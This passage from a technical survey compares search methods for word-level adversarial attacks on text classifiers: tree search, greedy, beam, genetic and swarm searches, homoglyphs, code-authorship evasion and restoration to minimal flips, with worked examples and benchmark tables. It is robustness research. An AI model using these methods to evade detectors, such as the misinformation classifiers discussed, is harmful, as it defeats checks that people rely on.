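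The bonus for each single word is 0.5 × √(2 ln 4), or about 0.833. Added to the drop from the original confidence of 0.852, and rounded only at the end, this gives:

| Erased word | Drop in confidence | UCT value |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.121 | 0.953 |
| great | 0 | 0.833 |
| superb | 0 | 0.833 |
| slow | −0.088 | 0.745 |

The search expands "funny" first, although it isn't part of the minimum flip. Erasing "funny" with "great" or "superb" leaves the drop at 0.121, and erasing it with "slow" reduces the drop to −0.029. None of the three pairs flips the prediction.

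The root now has 5 visits and "funny" has 2. The best pair under "funny" has a value of 0.121 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 2), or 0.710. The value of "great" has risen to 0.5 × √(2 ln 5), or 0.897, only because the search made a visit elsewhere. The search therefore goes back and expands "great" (or "superb", which has the same value). One of the new children is {great, superb}, where the confidence falls to 0.438 and the label flips.

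After this expansion, the search has run 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 tests. One of them repeats the pair "great" and "funny", so a program that skips repeats, as La Malfa and colleagues suggest, needs only 9. Testing all four single words and all six pairs also takes 10 tests. On a text this short, the tree search therefore saves at most one test over enumeration, and enumeration guarantees that no smaller flip exists.

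The bonus affects which answer the search finds. For α below about 0.196, the best pair under "funny" has a higher value than "great", so the search adds a third word to that pair. It then finds {great, superb, funny}, which flips the classifier but uses one more word than necessary, before it tests {great, superb}. With the larger α of 0.5, the search returns to "great" even though its record includes a zero.

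If the search continues after finding the minimum flip, it wastes its next queries. The vertex {great, superb} now has a drop of 0.414 and a UCT value of 1.003, compared with a UCT value of 0.947 for "superb" alone. The search therefore tries adding "funny" and "slow" to a set that already flips the label, which can't produce a smaller flip. The score has no penalty for depth, and the pseudocode has no rule to abandon a branch once it contains a flip, though both would be easy to add.

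The method of counting visits matters more on longer texts. Suppose the search has expanded one single-word vertex in a 50-word text. With the counts used here, it will extend a pair under that vertex only if the pair lowers the confidence by 0.81 more than an untried single word does. The search would therefore try nearly every single word as a starting point first, much as enumeration does. If every tested child counts as a visit to its parent, a lead of 0.12 is enough, and the search moves on to longer combinations much sooner. The pseudocode updates the counts once per expansion, which fits the first way of counting better, but it doesn't define the update.

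### Success rates on four datasets

La Malfa and colleagues tested the search on two kinds of neural network: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects patterns in short runs of words, and an LSTM, which processes the text in order. They chose plain versions of both, without tuning them to the task, to measure the robustness of baseline models.

The texts came from four datasets, 100 from each. IMDB contains film reviews, cut to at most 100 words, and SST contains single sentences from film reviews, cut to at most 25. AG News has four topics and a limit of 49 words, and NEWS has seven topics and a limit of 14. The embeddings were GloVe, a version of GloVe trained on Twitter posts, and a "Keras" embedding that the network learned along with the classification task. All embeddings in the table have 50 dimensions. The middle columns give the share of texts for which the search found a flip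 with the stated number of substitutions.

| Dataset | Embedding | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Keras | 6.0% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 18.2% | 30 s |
| IMDB | GloVe | 39.7% | 43.8% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 40 s |
| IMDB | GloVe Twitter | 47.0% | 44.1% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 54 s |
| AG News | Keras | 50.0% | 68.1% | 72.7% | 83.3% | 21 s |
| AG News | GloVe | 22.4% | 31.4% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 19 s |
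| AG News | GloVe Twitter | 21.4% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 38.0% | 18 s |
| SST | Keras | 52.2% | 64.8% | 74.7% | 78.0% | 8 s |
| SST | GloVe | 81.1% | 89.4% | 96.4% | 97.6% | 12 s |
| SST | GloVe Twitter | 78.1% | 88.3% | 94.1% | 95.3% | 12 s |
| NEWS | GloVe | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 76 s |
| NEWS | GloVe Twitter | 90.9% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 78 s |

The run times are averages for single substitutions, and La Malfa and colleagues say several substitutions took roughly as long. The averages ranged from 8 to 81 seconds across all the embeddings they tried. The NEWS texts were the shortest but took the longest, so length was not the main influence. A larger number of candidates per word may be the reason.

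Short texts were much easier to flip than long ones. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the label of a long review depends on many words spread over the text, while the label of a short one may depend on very few. The quality of the classifier probably mattered as well. With these GloVe embeddings, they report 62.5% accuracy on NEWS, where the search found one-word flips for 96.5% of the texts, and 89.2% accuracy on AG News, where it found them for 22.4%.

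The embedding affects the results both as part of the victim classifier and as the source of candidate words. The Keras embedding is trained on the labels, so words that suggest the same label end up close together. The neighbours of a positive word are therefore mostly positive, which leaves the search few words that could flip a review. This may account for much of the gap between 6.0% and 39.7% on IMDB. The order is reversed on AG News, but the Keras classifier's accuracy there was 69.2%, much lower than the GloVe classifier's.

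### What the rates reveal about the tree search

For single substitutions, the tree has only one level below the root. The first expansion tests every word position, so the selection rule has no effect. The one-word column therefore shows how many texts have a one-word flip among the candidate substitutions, and would be much the same for any method that tries each position in turn. Every flip in this column is a minimum flip, because a flip must change at least one word.

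A failure is less conclusive. If the 1,000 samples are independent draws, they miss about 37% of 1,000 candidates and about 90% of 10,000. La Malfa and colleagues imply that the runs with single substitutions were more thorough than this. They say they estimated the results for two or more substitutions from several random replacements, because covering all the combinations quickly becomes prohibitive.

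This explains why some of the rates fall as the number of substitutions rises. On IMDB with Twitter embeddings, success fell from 47.0% for one word to 44.1% for two. On NEWS with a 100-dimensional GloVe embedding, it fell from 100.0% for two words to 95.0% for three. An exhaustive search can never do worse with a larger allowance if that allowance includes all the smaller changes. But two positions with 1,000 candidate words each have a million combinations, and a 25-word text has 300 pairs of positions. A sample of 1,000 combinations can easily miss the one substitute that flips the label, or combine it with a second that undoes the flip, as erasing "slow" does in the toy review.

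The set of texts may also have differed between the columns. A rate such as 97.5% is impossible with exactly 100 texts, so La Malfa and colleagues must have left some out or used a different number. If the sets did differ, a fall of two or three points would be small enough to be due to chance.

La Malfa and colleagues also estimate how often the search succeeds at randomly chosen positions. On AG News with the Keras embedding, it succeeded for 15.6% of single words. If words acted independently, a random pair would include at least one such word 28.8% of the time (1 − 0.844²), close to the reported success rate of 27.5% for pairs. The expected and reported rates are similarly close for three words (39.9% and 38.3%) and four (49.3% and 47.9%). Most of the larger flips in this setting may therefore be one-word flips with unnecessary changes added. On IMDB with GloVe, the search succeeded for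 5.1% of single words, which predicts 9.9% for pairs, but the reported rate is 17.7%. Pairs like "great" and "superb", which have an effect only when changed together, could produce this gap.

La Malfa and colleagues do not compare MCTS with greedy search or random choices of positions using the same number of queries. Their results show that the attacked classifiers are fragile, but not that MCTS found flips a simpler search would have missed. They cite a theoretical guarantee that UCT finds a flip if one exists, but only as the number of rounds grows without limit.

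### Classifier errors and changes of meaning

Several of the published examples are clear mistakes by the classifier. The label of an AG News text about a player who had not won a major championship changed from sport to world news when "wrestling" replaced "champ", even though wrestling is also a sport. One network labelled "this is art paying homage to art" positive, but the label became negative when "graffiti" replaced "art". The new sentence has a different subject but is no more critical.

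In the two-word example, a classifier labelled "it's not horrible just horribly mediocre" negative. The search replaced "horrible" with "gratifying" and "horribly" with "decently", and the label became positive. The new label is wrong, since "it's not gratifying just decently mediocre" is hardly praise. The classifier apparently responds to the pleasant words and fails to account for the negation. An attack limited to synonyms could not have exposed this error, because each new word is close to the opposite of the one it replaced.

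In another case, a headline about the computer maker Dell leaving part of the Chinese market changed from science and technology to world news when "u.s." replaced "china". La Malfa and colleagues concede that the new word may be relevant to the new label, but argue that the main topic stays the same. They seem to be right, but the classifier had only 0.53 confidence in its first answer, so the flip reveals little about the word that changed. The search found replacements for 47 of that text's 48 words, compared with 3 of 33 for a text with a confidence of 0.75 and none of 42 for one with 0.86.

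The weakest example replaces "many" with "worst" in a positive film review. La Malfa and colleagues had calculated that the classifier was sensitive to changes at the word "many", while the explanation method LIME gave the word no importance. They ran the tree search as a check, and the substitution flipped the label to negative. But "worst" is strongly negative and might have flipped the label from many other positions. The result confirms that the classifier reacts to a new word in that position, but it doesn't show that "many" contributed to the positive label, which is what LIME is meant to measure. Erasing "many" would have been a better test.

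Most of these flips, then, are classifier errors, even though the meaning has changed. They are evidence of how the classifier handles unusual sentences, but poor evidence of how it handles paraphrases. La Malfa and colleagues report no human judgements of the altered texts, so we can't tell from a few selected examples how many of the flipped texts in the table kept their true label. They acknowledge that preserving the meaning would require a method that accounts for context.

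### Look-alike characters

Another way to preserve the meaning is to change individual characters instead of replacing whole words. MCTSBug, by Gao, Lanchantin and Qi, combines tree search with homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike. The Cyrillic letter "а", for example, looks the same as the Latin "a" but has a different code, so a word with the Cyrillic letter swapped in no longer matches its entry in a classifier's vocabulary. The same three researchers, with Soffa, earlier developed the misspelling attack DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018).

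Look-alike characters make the tree much simpler. If the victim classifier treats every altered word as unknown, each word effectively has only one substitute, whichever letter changes. Each vertex then needs one query instead of the 1,000 that La Malfa and colleagues use, and the search only has to choose which positions to change, as in the four-word example. But a program can detect the foreign characters and convert them back before the text reaches the classifier.

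This kind of change is also less effective against a large language model. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (2024) tested homoglyphs on ChatGPT without tree search, replacing every character in words that a separate sentiment tool rated as important. The homoglyphs did more damage than typing errors but less than synonyms, and ChatGPT remained fairly robust.

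### Disguising the author of a program

Tree search is easier to justify when a flip needs a longer sequence of changes. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) attacked classifiers that identify who wrote a piece of code. They built 36 automatic transformations that alter a program's style and are meant to keep its behaviour. One turns a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop, and another prints the output with a different function. They wanted to find a short sequence of transformations that changes the classifier's answer.

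Quiring and colleagues chose MCTS because a single transformation does not always change the classifier's score. When it doesn't, hill climbing has no score change to guide it, because it tests only the immediate neighbours of the current program. The same problem arises with "great" and "superb", and the tree of La Malfa and colleagues doesn't fully avoid it, because their method scores each vertex before adding further changes.

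Quiring and colleagues' variant looks further ahead. It draws random sequences of up to five transformations from the selected vertex and queries the classifier on the program each sequence produces. It adds the sequences to the tree, where sequences that begin with the same transformations share vertices, and records each final score at every vertex along the path. After a fixed number of rounds, it permanently applies the first-step transformation with the best average score and repeats the search from the resulting program. It selects vertices by alternating between the highest average score, the fewest visits and the widest spread of scores, as a rough substitute for UCT.

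The four-word example shows the benefit of looking ahead. Suppose that every sequence consists of two erasures, and that the search averages the drop in confidence over all the sequences that start with a given word:

| First word erased | Drop after one erasure | Average drop after two |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0.149 |
| superb | 0 | 0.149 |
| funny | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| slow | −0.088 | −0.068 |

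"Funny" looks best after one erasure, but "great" and "superb" look best after two, because erasing them together flips the classification and raises the average for each. Two-word sequences would therefore lead the search directly to the minimum flip, although computing these averages exactly already requires testing every pair. On a longer text, the search has to rely on samples, and a random sequence will seldom contain the right two words.

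Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on 1,632 programs by 204 people, each of whom had solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. One classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other included an LSTM. The classifiers identified the author with 90.4% and 88.4% accuracy, and the attack reduced both figures to about 1%. Making the code look like the work of one particular person was harder. In a group of 20 programmers, these imitations succeeded in 77.3% of cases against the random forest and 81.3% against the LSTM when the attacker had two samples of the target's code, and in 71.2% and 69.1% without them.

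Most successful attacks that only had to hide the author changed fewer than five lines, in programs that averaged 74 lines. All the altered programs still gave the right output on the contest's test data. Fifteen students and professionals asked to tell altered programs from originals were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These checks on meaning are much stronger than any available for the film reviews, because a computer can run a program and compare the output.

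The comparison with hill climbing is untested, however, because Quiring and colleagues did not run hill climbing on the same programs. A few changes, such as extra "include" lines, were often enough to hide a program's author from the random forest, and a simpler search might have found those too. Tree search probably helped more with the impersonations, which needed more than a few targeted changes.

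Tree search also suits code transformation better than word substitution. Each step offers at most 36 transformations, while a single word can have thousands of substitutes. The order of transformations can also matter, because one may create the code that another alters. With word substitution, only the final set of changes matters, and a tree that doesn't merge repeats contains each set of five positions 120 times, once for each order.

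### Transformers and large language models

La Malfa and colleagues left attention-based networks, such as BERT and large language models, for future work. Their success rates therefore apply to small networks of a kind that was already dated in 2020. There seems to be no later test of word-level tree search on attention-based classifiers, though this is hard to confirm.

The search can target a transformer, because it needs only the victim's confidences and a source of candidate words. A commercial language model that returns only a label would be a harder target, because the selection rule could use only the visit counts. Tree search is hardly needed for one-word flips, since Xu and colleagues found them for most texts on BERT by trying strong words at every position. No one has measured whether tree search finds flips with fewer word changes than a simpler search does on texts where changing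 one word is not enough.

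## Greedy, beam and population searches compared on equal terms

The simpler searches that tree search would have to beat differ mainly in how many partly changed texts they keep at a time. Greedy searches keep one, beam search keeps a few, and population searches keep dozens. None of them needs training, and nearly all need only the victim classifier's confidence scores.

### Removing words until a document's class changes

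An early search of this kind came from online advertising, where a firm that keeps ads off adult web pages has to explain why it blocked a particular page. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the document's class, if removing only some of them would not. *Counterfactual explanation algorithms for behavioral and textual data* calls such a set a counterfactual explanation. Removing a word means removing every occurrence, so a word that appears ten times counts as one change.

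Their algorithm, SEDC, first removes each word on its own and records the classifier's score. In each round, it then takes the set of words on its list whose removal lowers the score most, tries adding each of the other words to it, and puts the new sets on the list. The set it takes may be smaller than those it has just tried. When a set changes the class, SEDC saves it and skips all larger sets that contain it. It stops after 30 rounds. This is a *best-first search*. The tree search of La Malfa and colleagues also becomes a best-first search without its bonus for rarely visited branches.

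For a linear classifier with two classes, the first flip that SEDC finds is always a minimum flip. The score of such a classifier is

f = β₀ + Σ β_j x_j,

where x_j measures how prominent word j is in the document (for example, how often it occurs), β_j is the word's weight and β₀ is a constant. Removing word j lowers the score by β_j x_j, whichever other words are missing. SEDC therefore removes the words in order of β_j x_j. This is the ranking shortcut for perceptrons, and it works for the same reason: no other set of the same size lowers the score by more.

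The argument fails for a nonlinear classifier, because a word's contribution depends on which other words are present. Martens and Provost also give no guarantee for more than two classes, because a word that supports the current class may support a rival just as much. If every class has a linear score and the highest score wins, one can find the minimum by ranking the words separately by their effect on the current class's lead over each rival, then taking the flip that changes the fewest words.

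Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a linear and a nonlinear classifier. To look for flips that needed fewer words, they tried replacing two words of an explanation with one other word, three with two, and so on. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation. The result is encouraging for SEDC, but they skipped the check whenever it needed more than 5,000 combinations. The percentage may also include explanations for the linear classifier, which could not be shortened.

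### Word importance ranking, greedy search and beam search

A neural network has no fixed weight for each word, so *word importance ranking* estimates a word's importance by how much the victim's confidence falls when that word is missing. It then goes through the words from most to least important, replaces each with the substitute that lowers the confidence most, and stops as soon as the predicted label flips. For a text of W words with T candidates each, the ranking takes W queries and each change takes up to T more, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

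The estimates can come from deleting each word, from replacing it with the unknown token, or from the size of the gradient at that word, which requires access to the network. PWWS multiplies the effect of replacing a word with the unknown token by the effect of the word's best substitute. This takes more computation because PWWS has to test every substitute before it makes its first change.

A ranking describes the original text and may be out of date after the first change. *Greedy search* avoids this by testing every substitute at every position, making the best change, and then testing the remaining positions again on the new text. The first round takes W × T queries and the second (W − 1) × T. If the search changes every word, the total is T × W(W + 1)/2, so the worst-case number of queries grows with the square of the text's length.

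*Beam search* works the same way but keeps the b best texts after each round and extends all of them. Greedy search is the special case b = 1. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* notes that wider beams find better solutions but take longer.

### Genetic search and particle swarms

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of altered texts and combines them. In the version that Yoo and colleagues tested, each member of the population starts with one changed word. The algorithm draws pairs of parents, favoring those closer to a flip, and creates a child from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. (Other versions cut both parents at one point and join a piece of each.) It then replaces a random word in the child with the best available substitute. The best text of each generation survives unchanged.

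In *particle swarm optimisation*, as Morris and colleagues describe it, each particle has a position in the search space and a velocity. For text, a position is an altered text, and a particle moves towards another position by copying some of that text's words. In each round, every particle makes a random one-word substitution, chosen from all possible substitutions. It then copies words from the best text it has visited and the best text any particle has visited.

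Yoo and colleagues used 60 members and at most 20 rounds for both population searches. The following table gives their formulas for how the number of queries grows, where p is the population size and g is the number of rounds. The last column applies the search rules to a 120-word text with ten candidates per word. It assumes that the fifth change flips the label in the first three searches, and gives the approximate maximum number of queries for the two population searches.

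| Search | Queries grow with | Queries in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking | W × T | 170 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 5,900 |
| Beam, width 8 | b × W² × T | 38,800 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | up to 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | up to 1,440,000 |

The number of substitutes the genetic algorithm tests doesn't depend on the length of the text, because it tests substitutes for only one word in each child. Particle swarm optimisation tests all positions for every particle.

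### The searches on the four-word example

In the toy example, where the review consists of "great", "superb", "funny" and "slow" and words can only be erased, "funny" is the only word whose removal lowers the confidence. Deletion ranking uses four evaluations to identify it. The method then erases "funny", "great" and "superb" in that order, which takes three more evaluations, and the label flips after the third erasure.

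Greedy search also starts by erasing "funny". The second round tests the three pairs that include it, and the best of them leaves the confidence at 0.731, the same as erasing only "funny". The search must still choose a pair, so it erases "great" or "superb" next. The third round tests two sets of three words and finds the three-word flip.

A beam of width 2 keeps "funny" and one of the two tied words, for example "great". It extends both, and the results include {great, superb}.

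| Search | Evaluations | Words erased |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking | 7 | great, superb, funny |
| Greedy | 9 | great, superb, funny |
| Best-first (SEDC), to its first flip | 9 | great, superb, funny |
| Beam, width 2 | 10 | great, superb |

If SEDC continues after its first flip, it runs out of promising sets that contain "funny", goes back to "great" or "superb", and finds the minimum flip by its thirteenth evaluation.

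The beam succeeds here partly because there is only one distracting word. Suppose the review also contains "neat", which adds 0.1 points. Erasing "neat" lowers the confidence slightly, so a beam of width 2 keeps "funny" and "neat" and drops both words of the minimum flip. It then returns the same three words as greedy search. A beam of width 3 would find the two-word flip. In general, the beam has to be wide enough to keep a change that has no effect on its own, and a long text has many words with small effects that rank above it.

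A genetic algorithm can combine changes that are useless separately, since a child of {great} and {superb} may inherit both erasures. But it isn't designed to prefer small flips. Suppose that 60 members start with 15 copies of each single erasure, and each child then loses one more random word. Under Yoo and colleagues' rules, a child has about a 10% chance of being the two-word flip and a 6% chance of being the three-word flip, so at least one of the 59 children is the three-word flip about 98% of the time. The algorithm returns the text with the lowest confidence in the original label, which is 0.269 for the three-word flip and 0.438 for the two-word flip. It therefore nearly always returns the three-word flip, and it uses about 120 evaluations even though the text has only 15 altered versions.

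### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search fails on the example because "great" and "superb" matter only together, so the changes lack the diminishing returns of a submodular value. In the notation of Lei and colleagues, f(S) is the best score for the target label that changes within the set of positions S can produce. Submodularity then means that, for every set X inside a larger set Y and every position x outside Y,

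f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y).

The 63% guarantee for greedy search follows from this. Suppose the best set of m positions would raise f by G. At any point in the search, adding all m would close the remaining gap to G. With diminishing returns, at least one of them closes at least 1/m of that gap on its own, and greedy search picks a position at least as good. After m rounds, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of G is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%, so greedy search has gained at least 63% of G.

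For m = 2, at most a quarter of the best possible value is left if the function is submodular, so greedy search must gain at least 75% of it. In the four-word example, the best pair lowers the score for "positive" by 2 points, but greedy search's first two erasures lower it by 0.75, or 37.5% of the best, so the function is not submodular.

The guarantee covers the score after a fixed number of changes, not the number of changes needed for a flip. Gaining 63% of the best possible value may not change the label. The guarantee still implies a weaker limit on the size of the flip. Suppose the minimum flip has four words and 90% of its gain would be enough to change the label. Each greedy change closes at least a quarter of the remaining gap, so nine changes are always enough (1 − 0.75⁹ is about 92.5%). Greedy search could therefore return a flip more than twice the minimum size, even on a submodular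 problem.

Lei and colleagues prove that f is submodular for two kinds of network:

- a convolutional network without dropout or softmax, if its windows of words don't overlap, its final weights are all non-negative, and no permitted substitution lowers the response of any filter;
- a recurrent network whose internal state is a single number, if its recurrent and output weights are positive and its activation function is non-decreasing and concave, which means that it flattens out as its input rises.

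A filter in a convolutional network responds to a pattern of words, and the network passes on only the filter's highest response anywhere in the text. Once one substitution has produced a high response, a second one elsewhere adds little, so returns diminish. This holds only if no substitution lowers a response. "Great" and "superb" behave like two words that trigger the same filter. Removing one has no effect because the other still gives the highest response, and the response falls only when both are gone. Taking the maximum therefore produces diminishing returns when changes add evidence for the new label, but increasing returns when they remove evidence for the old one.

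The other conditions are also restrictive. The windows of a text network usually overlap, and its final weights usually have both signs. ReLU is not concave, and the usual S-shaped activation functions are concave only for positive inputs. One of the networks Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 numbers in its internal state. The theorems make it plausible that greedy search works well on some classifiers, but they don't cover the classifiers in ordinary use.

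Lei and colleagues' own search partly avoids the problem by testing words together. It uses the gradient to choose five words, tries combinations of substitutes for them and keeps the best. Against a convolutional network, with up to 20% of the words replaced, it succeeded on 45.4% of news articles, 45.3% of emails and 55.9% of Yelp reviews. Greedy search with the same candidates succeeded on 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%, and took three to five times as long. Joint testing may not explain the whole difference, because the classifier ran with 5% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise can hide the effect of a single word.

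### One benchmark for all the searches

New attacks often introduce both a new search and a new set of permitted substitutes, so a higher success rate may be due to either. Yoo and colleagues therefore ran all the searches in the same search spaces. Their 2020 study is still the most useful baseline for these methods.

The searches attacked two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM, using 1,000 Yelp reviews, 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs and 500 short movie reviews. Substitute words came from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet or WordNet, and had to match the original word's part of speech. For each source, substitutes also had to meet a minimum similarity of 0.9 on one or more automatic measures. No search could change the same word twice or replace very common words such as "the".

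These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews with counter-fitted embeddings and no limit on queries:

| Search | Success rate | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.18% |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 6.16% |
| Ranking by unknown token | 33.2% | 187 | 6.48% |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.85% |
| Ranking by PWWS | 35.3% | 259 | 4.36% |
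| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.41% |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 3.26% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.20% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.06% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.61% |

The last column covers only texts that every search flipped, so no search can look better by failing on the difficult texts. Beam search changed 3.20% of the words on average, so the true minimum can't average more than that. Deletion ranking therefore changed more than twice as many words as necessary. Beam search may not have reached the minimum, because its average was still falling slightly as the beam got wider.

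Particle swarm optimisation had the highest success rate but changed about twice as many words as beam search, probably because its texts accumulate changes from round to round, needed or not, and the search stops at the first flip. It is a good way to find out whether a text can be flipped at all, since at least 4.5% of the reviews withstood the widest beam but not the swarm. But the number of words it changes is a poor estimate of the minimum unless a later step undoes the unnecessary changes. The results were similar for the LSTM on the same reviews, where greedy search changed 4.04% of words, deletion ranking 5.86% and particle swarm 6.70%.

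The genetic algorithm performed worst for the number of queries it used. It used more queries than beam search with width 8 in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm optimisation's success rate was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than that beam search's, but it used about six times as many queries, even with one extreme case excluded.

The choice of search matters much less on short texts. For BERT on SNLI with embedding substitutes, greedy search and both beam searches each changed 5.59% of words, and greedy search needed an average of only seven queries. Most of these flips probably changed a single word. Greedy search tests every one-word substitution in its first round, so it can't miss a one-word flip on a task with two labels and rarely will with three. Deletion ranking can miss one because it may change an important word without flipping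 the label before it reaches the word that would have flipped it alone.

Yoo and colleagues also compared success rates under fixed query limits of up to 20,000 for Yelp reviews and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both kinds of review, the word importance rankings had the highest success rates when few queries were allowed, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and word importance ranking for longer texts when time is short.

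Attacks on transformers such as BERT may be approximately submodular. The small gap between greedy search and beam search is consistent with this, but only weak evidence for it. A 120-word review with ten candidates per word has 1,200 single substitutions, and a beam of width 8 keeps only eight of them. If a flip needs two changes that have no effect separately, both searches will usually miss it, so the gap will be small even if such pairs are common.

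The benchmark included neither a policy trained by reinforcement learning nor Monte Carlo tree search. Zang and colleagues compared their learned policy with a greedy, a genetic and a particle swarm search, but they ran each in a different search space and did not include beam search. So no common test ranks all the methods by how few words they change to flip the classifier.

### Newer comparisons

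The clearest recent test of greedy search against exact search comes from programming by example, where a system infers a program from sample inputs and outputs, and an attacker can alter some of the samples. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) compares greedy search, a beam of width 32 and exact search on small constructed tasks. On tasks where one change could not succeed but two could, exact search and beam search succeeded and greedy search failed. The first change often looked harmless until the second was made, as with "great" and "superb". These tasks are small enough for exact search, so the beam's success may not carry over to long texts with thousands of possible substitutions.

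For text, *BeamAttack* (2023) reduces the number of queries in beam search by going through the words one at a time, so the number grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At each word, the texts from the previous step compete with the newly changed ones, so the search can leave a word unchanged if changing it doesn't help. But the result now depends on the order in which the search visits the words. If a beam of width 2 goes through the four-word example in order of importance, both surviving texts have lost "funny" by the time the search reaches "superb", and the search again erases three words.

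Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, added the option to delete words and tested the attack on five misinformation tasks. Against a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to resist attacks, it changed the label of 87% to 100% of the texts, depending on the task, compared with 32% to 79% for BERT-Attack. Since the attacks did not share a search space, the higher success rates can't all be credited to the beam search. Against a BERT rumour detector, however, the beam search needed roughly twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm. People judged a sample of the altered texts, all from one task, and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

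*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* proposes a local search, which improves a solution through small changes. The paper reports a guarantee of approximate quality in general cases. In its tests on 26 models and eight datasets, the search usually needed about a tenth as many queries as other methods to reach high success rates.

The most recent evolutionary attack is GAversary, by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. It is a genetic algorithm that chooses substitutes to fit the four words on either side of the gap. Singh and colleagues compared it with BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT, and A2T, which ranks words by gradient and uses counter-fitted embeddings. The results against BERT were:

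| Texts | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | BAE | 84.2% | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| Movie reviews | A2T | 84.2% | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| Movie reviews | GAversary | 84.2% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| AG News | BAE | 95.1% | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| AG News | A2T | 95.1% | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| AG News | GAversary | 95.1% | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

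GAversary did the most damage and changed the most words, but the comparison is not on equal terms. It has no similarity or part-of-speech requirement, so it can use substitutes that the other attacks would reject. It also changes more words because every member of its first population already has up to five changed words, in movie reviews that average 20 words. Its average flip takes about four word changes, which is close to what the algorithm starts with.

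Judging by the query counts, evolution seems to have contributed little. Singh and colleagues give the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another. Even at 20, 133 queries are enough for only six or seven generations, and fewer if testing candidate substitutes also uses queries. The score does not reward changing fewer words, and they propose a penalty for each replacement as future work.

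## Shrinking a flip and checking that none is smaller

Most searches stop at the first flip they find, even if some of its changes are unnecessary. The simplest remedy is *restoration*, which puts the original words back one at a time. It keeps each original word if the label stays flipped and redoes the change if the label reverts. Each test needs only the label, so restoration also works on a victim classifier that doesn't output its confidences.

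In the four-word example, deletion ranking and greedy search both erased "great", "superb" and "funny". Restoration corrects this in three evaluations:

| Word put back | Words still erased | Score | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | superb, funny | 1.00 | positive | erase "great" again |
| superb | great, funny | 1.00 | positive | erase "superb" again |
| funny | great, superb | −0.25 | **negative** | keep "funny" |

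Deletion ranking found its three-word flip in seven evaluations. Restoration then reduces it to the minimum flip in three more, for a total of ten, as many as a beam of width 2 needed.

One pass isn't always enough. Suppose the toy classifier also subtracts a constant 0.5, so that erasing all four words gives −0.5, a flip. Putting "funny" back raises the score to 0.25, so it has to stay erased. Putting "slow" back instead lowers the score to −1.5, and "funny" can then return too, with a score of −0.75. A single pass that tests "funny" before "slow" would therefore erase one word too many. Repeating the passes until no word can return solves this, and takes at most k(k + 1)/2 evaluations for a flip of k words.

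### Irreducible flips and minimum flips

Restoration with repeated passes ends at an *irreducible flip*, where putting back any one changed word undoes the flip. An irreducible flip may not be a minimum flip. Suppose erasing word a flips the label, and so does erasing b and c together, but not b or c alone. If restoration starts with all three erased and puts a back first, the label stays flipped. It then can't put back b or c without losing the flip, so it stops at {b, c}, even though erasing a alone would have been enough.

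The same thing happens in the four-word example with substitutes. Changing "great" to "fine", "superb" to "solid" and "funny" to "dire" gives a score of −2.25. If "funny" is restored first, the process ends with "fine" and "solid", a two-word flip. If either of the other words is restored first, it ends with "dire" alone, the minimum flip. The classifier's confidence can't be used to choose which word to restore first, because the score is −0.25 in each case.

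The difference can be large. If changing one word flips the label, and changing 20 others also flips it but only when all 20 change, restoration can stop at 20 changes. If the first flip doesn't include that one word, restoring words in any order won't find it.

### Restoring words and searching again

A search can do better than plain restoration by choosing new substitutes for the words that remain changed. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in an attack called TAMPERS. The attack first narrows down which words to change. It gives each content word up to 50 candidates from WordNet and HowNet with the same part of speech, and measures the word's importance by the largest drop in confidence that any candidate causes. It then replaces words in order of importance, each with its most effective candidate, until the label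 flips.

From then on, TAMPERS considers only the positions it has changed. It restores the original word at the least important one and runs a genetic algorithm over the others, with ten texts per generation and at most 100 generations. If the algorithm finds a flip, TAMPERS restores the next word and runs the algorithm again. It stops at the first failure and returns the last flip it found.

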